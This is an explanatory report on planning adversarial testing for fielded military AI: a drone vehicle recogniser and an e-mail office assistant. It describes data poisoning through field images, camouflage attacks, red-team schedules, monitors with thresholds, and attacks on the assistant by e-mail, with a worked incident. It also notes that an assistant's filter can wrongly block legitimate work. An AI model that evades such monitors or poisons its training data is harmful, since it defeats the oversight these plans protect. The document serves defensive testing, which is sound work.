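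Serious attack testing could fit within a 30-day limit. Automated reruns of known attacks take hours or days, and a ten-day search by human attackers would also fit into a month. But the testers would need staff, a copy of the system and access to the model on the first day. The Pentagon has shortened the time available while cutting the office that oversees testing and leaving most of its Responsible AI posts empty. If it wants to keep the deadline, restoring that capacity would improve security more than adding another requirement to a manual that excludes these models.

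## What should the test plan contain?

A plan for testing a fielded system against attack needs eleven items:

- the attackers it assumes and what they can reach
- the harm each attack could do to the mission, and so its priority
- a baseline
- monitors and their thresholds
- tests with injected attacks
- a schedule for the red team
- retest triggers, and an expiry date for each result
- response steps, and the people who may order them
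- protection for the test data
- access to the supplier's model, logs and training data
- staff and money until the system retires

Each item in the test plan needs figures, dates and job titles. Staff who are told only to "monitor performance regularly" won't know what to measure, on which day, or which results should concern them.

### Attackers, harm and the baseline

An entry for an attacker should state what the attacker wants, what they can reach, what they know about the model and how many attempts they can make. For System A, the drone's vehicle recogniser, one entry might describe an army that can paint, cover and move its own vehicles and practise on a public vehicle detector, but cannot access the training computers. Without such an entry, a red team's report of "no success" means little, because nobody knows which attacker the team was imitating.

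The plan also needs to define a successful attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it is feasible for the assumed attacker and makes the AI behave in a way that defeats an operational objective. By that standard, an attack that makes the AI miss a missile launcher counts, but one that makes it mislabel a truck doesn't count if an analyst corrects the label in time.

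The plan should express harm in units that matter to the mission, such as hours without knowing where a launcher is. Otherwise testers may spend their time on the attacks that are easiest to run.

The baseline records how the approved system performs when nobody is attacking it. Testers should measure it on the equipment the system will run on in the field, because developers may have to compress a model to fit a smaller computer, which can change its performance. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 also warns that the same training data can produce a different model each time. Suppose developers train System A's recogniser five times on the same images, and its detection rate varies between 94.6% and 95.3%. Staff would then know that a change of half a point from one month to the next is no reason to suspect poisoning, and they wouldn't have to choose between investigating every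 small change and ignoring them all.

Human performance is a poor baseline. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems points out that "detects targets as well as humans" could refer to the best human or the average one.

### Monitors, tests and triggers

Every monitor needs a threshold, a named post that receives its alarms, and a time limit for looking at them. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to use, lists "a monitor that nobody owns" among the weaknesses that can exist around a model with good test scores.

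The entry on injected attacks lists their number, types and dates, and how many the monitors may miss. If a programme leaves this entry out, its monitors will not be tested until a real attack occurs.

The plan should set the red team's dates, hours, skills and access, and reserve time afterwards for repairs. The National Academies committee called for "a very close relationship between red-teaming and T&E". In practice, each attack the red team discovers should go into the set that ordinary testers rerun.

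Not every change to a system should trigger a retest. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends retesting after changes that could materially affect a finding of robustness, with more extensive retesting for riskier changes. One practitioner in the study cautioned against reassessing a system after every minor change. Test results should also have an expiry date, so that the system is retested even if nobody notices a change and an old pass isn't mistaken for a current one.

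### The response and the test data

The response entry lists who may withdraw a permission, return to an older model or switch the system off, with a deputy and a deadline for each decision. It also names the fallback. Without this entry, the night shift may have no authority to act.

Test data need protection from attackers as well as developers, since an attacker who sees the test images learns which vehicles and conditions the tests don't cover. Under Manual 5000.101, programmes appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the data. The plan should name that agent, list everyone who has seen the images and require some of the images to be replaced every year.

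### The contract and the budget

The contract should secure the data and models that Manual 5000.101 lists. The Department of Defense's guidebook adds the model's performance history, details of the development process and diagnostic instrumentation. This instrumentation records how the system reached a decision and can show whether a correct answer was luck. On a drone, it adds weight and uses space and power, so the designers need to know about it early.

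Suppliers may regard some of this material as a trade secret, especially synthetic training data, such as computer-generated images. The guidebook suggests inviting bids with different levels of sharing and asking testers what each level would save. Suppose a supplier wants an extra $375,000 over five years to hand over System A's training images and every old version of the model. Without them, testers would need an extra $250,000 range test every year. Buying access would save a net $875,000 over the five years.

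If the supplier refuses, the plan should include the extra tests and their cost. It should also set a retention period for logs. Poisoning may take months to show, so a supplier that deletes training records after 90 days could destroy the evidence before anyone asks for it.

The budget has to cover the period after fielding, when the guidebook expects that monitoring and regression testing could be substantial. Retirement also costs money, and Department of Defense guidance on cybersecurity risk covers AI systems until their disposal. An opponent can study the model on a discarded drone just as on a captured one, so someone has to erase the copies of the model and decide which records investigators might still need.

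### Ranking attacks by mission consequence

Few programmes can afford to test every attack thoroughly. The tabletop exercise in the Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) also provides a way to rank them. The department designed it for cyberattacks, but planners can apply the same steps to deceptive paint and poisoned data. A team of users describes a mission, and a team of four to eight attackers looks for ways to make it fail. They then rank the attacks:

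1. The users define five levels of impact. In one of the guide's examples, a delay of less than 5 minutes is level 1 and a delay of more than 2.5 hours is level 5.
2. The attackers rate each attack's likelihood from 1 to 5, based on its cost and its chance of working.
3. The users rate its impact on the mission.
4. Analysts plot the two ratings on a five-by-five matrix.
5. For each attack, the analysts recommend testing the system, accepting the risk, reducing it or studying it further.

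The Department of War advises users to settle the impact scale early, because the longer they wait, the more they may adjust the ratings to fit what they already believe. It also asks users to explain each likelihood rating, since "easy" or "moderate" alone doesn't help a tester.

The likelihood rating does not estimate whether anyone will attempt the attack. This makes the method usable for AI, where public cases don't provide such an estimate. But an opponent may strongly prefer one of two attacks with the same rating, so a programme with good intelligence should take that preference into account.

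The matrix comes from a NIST guide to risk assessment and gives more weight to impact than to likelihood. An attack with impact 5 and likelihood 2 is a moderate risk, while one with impact 2 and likelihood 5 is a low risk. System A's ranking might look like this.

| Attack on System A | Impact | Likelihood | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netting or paint on missile launchers | 5 | 4 | Very high | Test at a range every year |
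| Poisoning through field images | 5 | 3 | High | Test every monthly model |
| Replacing the model on the training computers | 5 | 2 | Moderate | Reduce the risk with access controls |
| Studying a captured drone | 4 | 3 | Moderate | Study further |
| Jamming the data link | 3 | 5 | Moderate | Test with the drone's other radio equipment |
| Harmless patterns that trigger the fallback | 2 | 4 | Low | Accept |

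These ratings only put attacks in order, so a planner can't use them to calculate how much a defence would help. Where the harm has a real unit, such as hours or dollars, Srivastava uses a formula:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average harm

Suppose the recogniser misses a netted launcher on 80% of flights, other sensors and analysts miss half of those launchers, and six hours of tracking are lost each time they all miss one. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.4 hours per flight. Retraining that halves the recogniser's failures would cut this to 1.2 hours. A thermal camera that reduces the other misses from 50% to 20% would cut it to 0.96 hours, so the camera is the better choice if the two are priced the same. Each figure needs its own test. To measure the 50%, testers have to make the recogniser fail and check whether the other sensors or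 analysts find the launcher.

Srivastava keeps the harm rating unchanged even when a safeguard exists, and gives credit for the safeguard only after it has worked in a realistic failure. Nobody has yet tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions, but this rule at least prevents a programme from relying on an untested safeguard.

### Linking claims to evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues propose one for military AI in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). The case's main claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk.

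Kapusta and colleagues argue that specialists who work separately can each approve a system with a serious flaw. For example, penetration testers may look only for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, so neither group tries the deceptive pattern that would make the robot move dangerously.

The main claim has to be specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming the system and model versions, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk. System A's claim might be that approved versions find at least 93% of ordinary vehicles on daytime flights over the northern region with the current camera, and that staff can contain a suspected attack within 24 hours. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of current methods, engineers often use Goal Structuring Notation,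 a type of diagram, to connect such a claim to its evidence. The table breaks System A's claim into smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Depends on | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recogniser finds at least 93% of ordinary vehicles | Test on 2,000 withheld images | Model, camera, region | One monthly version |
| The monitors detect at least 90% of listed attacks | 61 injected attacks, no more than 2 missed | Monitors, thresholds, list of attacks | 6 months |
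| Staff contain a suspected attack within 24 hours | Unannounced exercise | Staff, procedures, fallback | 12 months |
| Outsiders can't change the training data | Penetration test | Network, accounts | 12 months |

If engineers replace the camera, testers have to remeasure the detection rate and recheck the monitors, but the exercise and the penetration test remain valid. Srivastava proposes recording these dependencies, the configuration and an expiry date with every piece of evidence.

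For systems that change often, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes claims that compare each version with an earlier one. System A's fixed minimum of 93% also keeps small monthly losses from adding up unnoticed.

A well-organized assurance case can still be wrong. For example, if testers use the same photographs to check each monthly model and to prepare the injected attacks, a gap in those photographs weakens both tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence without considering such shared causes of failure.

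### How much ordinary performance to give up

Training a recogniser on attack images can make it worse at finding ordinary vehicles, so the plan needs a limit on the loss. Suppose the training raises detection of treated vehicles from 5% to 60%. The largest loss worth accepting is:

acceptable loss = q × v × g / (1 − q)

Here q is the share of vehicles that the opponent has treated, v is the value of finding a treated vehicle compared with an ordinary one, and g is the gain in detecting treated vehicles, in this case 55 percentage points.

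| Share of vehicles treated | Acceptable loss if a treated vehicle is worth 5 ordinary ones | If it is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 1 in 100 | 2.8 points | 11.1 points |

Nobody knows the true share of treated vehicles, and the opponent can change it. The commander who has to deal with the missed vehicles should therefore make the decision, not the developers. A commander who expects about one vehicle in a hundred to be treated, and counts each treated vehicle as worth at least five ordinary ones, could reasonably set the limit at 2 points.

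The plan also needs a minimum performance level for each vehicle type, because improving a model's average performance can make its worst failures worse, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook.

The test set must also be large enough to measure the loss. With 400 images, the margin of error around a 95% detection rate is about 2 points, as large as the limit. With 2,000 images, it is about 1 point.

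Testers should measure the gain on patterns that the developers have never seen, since the opponent can switch patterns.

For System B, the office assistant, the loss comes mostly from a filter blocking legitimate work. At 50,000 requests a day, a 0.1% limit on wrongly blocked requests allows 50 a day. The plan should set a separate limit for urgent tasks, because delaying one warning matters more than delaying 50 lunch invitations.

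### A worked plan for System A

All the figures in this plan are invented. A real programme would replace them with its own measurements.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Attackers | An army that can treat and move its vehicles and practise on public detectors, but can't reach the training computers |
| Mission harm | Worst case: losing a missile launcher for over 6 hours. Netting, paint and poisoned field images have priority |
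| Baseline | 95% of vehicles found in 2,000 withheld images; 38 of 40 reference photographs for each of ten types; analysts correct 2.0% of detections |
| Monitors | Daily: cumulative sum of corrections, alarm above 3. Weekly: compare the current and approved models on 10,000 images, alarm if 20 newly missed vehicles share a type and place |
| Limits for each new model | At least 93% of vehicles in the withheld images, and 32 of 40 photographs for every type |
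| Injected attacks | 61 in January and 61 in July, with no more than 2 misses each time |
| Red team | 400 hours in January, followed by 5 days at a test range |
| Retest triggers and expiry | New camera, region, model design, training method or data source; any unexplained alarm. Range results expire after 12 months |
| Response | Duty officer orders checks by eye within 4 hours. Mission commander decides on an older model within 24 hours. Repair enters service within 15 working days |
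| Test data | The test organisation holds the images and replaces a fifth of them each year |
| Supplier access | All model versions, training images and records of origin for 24 months, available within 24 hours |
| Staff and money | One test manager, two part-time analysts and $1 million a year; a separate sum to erase the models at retirement |

In January, the monitors pass their test. At the range, the red team finds a netting pattern that reduces detection to 5%. The developers add images of netted vehicles to the March retraining. This changes the training method, so in addition to the usual monthly checks, the testers inject another 61 attacks and spend an extra day at the range.

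The March model finds 93.4% of vehicles in the withheld images, a loss of 1.6 points. It finds the vehicle in at least 35 of 40 photographs for every type, and 60% of vehicles with patterns that weren't in its training data. The commander approves it, and the testers keep a copy as the new reference. The penetration test and the staff exercise are still valid, so nobody repeats them. The April and May models use the same method and need only the monthly checks.

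The June model passes those checks too. But on 9 June, the weekly comparison finds 50 vehicles that the March model detected and the June model missed. Forty of them are fuel trucks parked under trees in one valley. The daily monitor, which counts only corrections, hasn't raised an alarm. The monthly checks missed the fault because every reference photograph of a fuel truck shows it in the open.

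Within four hours, the duty officer has analysts checking all images of the valley by eye. The developers run the April and May models on the 40 images. The April model detects 38 of the trucks and the May model detects 31, so the next day the mission commander approves going back to the April model.

The records of origin show that the May and June training data included 120 images of heavily netted fuel trucks under the same trees. Earlier models had missed these trucks, so no analyst saw them and the images entered the training data as empty ground. The recogniser learned from them to ignore fuel trucks under trees, even trucks without netting. The opponent may have intended this, or may only have been hiding the trucks.

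The programme can repair the model before settling the question. The developers remove the 120 images and hold back others from the valley until a second sensor confirms what they show. The testers spend half a day at the range photographing their own fuel trucks under trees. The repaired model finds 37 trucks in 40 of these photographs and still finds over 93% of vehicles in the withheld images. It enters service on 29 June, within the 15-day limit.

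After the review, the testers change the plan. In May, the weekly comparison had found about nine missed fuel trucks each week, well below the limit of 20, but adding up the results over four weeks would have raised an alarm in the third week. The testers adopt that rule, add photographs of every vehicle type under trees, and include such vehicles in July's injected attacks. The following January, the range results expire and the team returns to the range.

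### What changes for System B

Anyone can send System B an e-mail, so its plan should assume that attackers will make many low-effort attempts. The greater difficulty is that the supplier may change the model without notice, and the operator can't keep a frozen copy for comparison.

The contract can reduce this problem. The operator should ask for a fixed model version, 30 days' notice of ordinary changes and same-day notice of urgent security fixes. It should also ask for logs, incident reports and written permission to attack the service, since the supplier might otherwise ban the testers' accounts. A fixed version may lack protection against newer attacks, so the plan should include a date for moving to the next one.

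The plan should also say how often the operator resends saved requests to check for undeclared changes. Every morning, a program could send 150 ordinary requests and 50 known attacks to a test account that can't contact anyone outside. If about 9 of the ordinary requests (6%) normally lead to a different action from the one on record, an alarm set at 20 should go off by chance less than once a year. The operator should count the attacks separately, because a change may affect only the model's resistance to them. If one attack in 50 normally succeeds, six successes in one morning would be a reason to act.

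After an alarm, the operator treats the model as new. Within an hour, staff require an employee's approval for every message to an outside address, and a program reruns all 200 known attacks. The rerun costs $500 at the earlier price. Staff remove the approval step if the results are within the plan's limits, and otherwise keep it while the red team investigates.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an updated component may need only local checks if it keeps the same interface contract, the agreed rules for how it works with other parts. Relying on local checks alone is risky for a language model, because an update can change its behavior considerably while its input and output formats stay the same.

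System B's assurance case should therefore rely mainly on safeguards that the operator controls. Srivastava wants every limit on an AI system's authority to work through "a mechanism that does not depend on model output". If the mail server blocks files sent to unapproved addresses, it will block them no matter which model the supplier is running. Testers still have to check that the server blocks these files and that the assistant can't change the list of approved addresses.

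### What to cut first

System A's $1 million a year pays for the following.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Staff who manage tests and answer alarms | $300,000 |
| Five days at the range | $250,000 |
| Weekly comparison of models | $100,000 |
| Reserve for unplanned retests | $100,000 |
| Red team, 400 hours | $75,000 |
| Access to the supplier's material | $75,000 |
| Checks of monthly models | $60,000 |
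| Two rounds of injected attacks | $40,000 |

If the programme loses $200,000, it should first shorten the range test from five days to two, which saves $150,000. Testers should keep the attacks on missile launchers and drop those with a low mission risk.

Reducing the red team's time to 240 hours saves another $30,000. This may leave some flaws undiscovered, but the developers may not have time to repair everything that a longer search would find. Dropping the July round of injected attacks saves the last $20,000. The program then has to rely on the January result for 12 months instead of 6, and the assurance case should record the greater uncertainty. Any change to the monitors would still require a new round.

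In the year described above, the reserve covered the $95,000 cost of the March retest and the June photographs. Without it, the programme would have had to delay the repair or put it into service untested. The reserve can still look like an easy saving because it goes unspent in a quiet year.

Old models, logs and records of origin should be among the last things cut, because they cost little to keep and nobody can recreate them after an attack. The programme also needs someone to respond to alarms, or the money it spends on monitors is wasted.

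If the budget can't cover even these, the operator should reduce what the system is allowed to do. System A could fly only where another sensor covers the same ground, and System B could lose its permission to make payments. The operator would then have fewer attacks to test for, and a successful one would do less harm.
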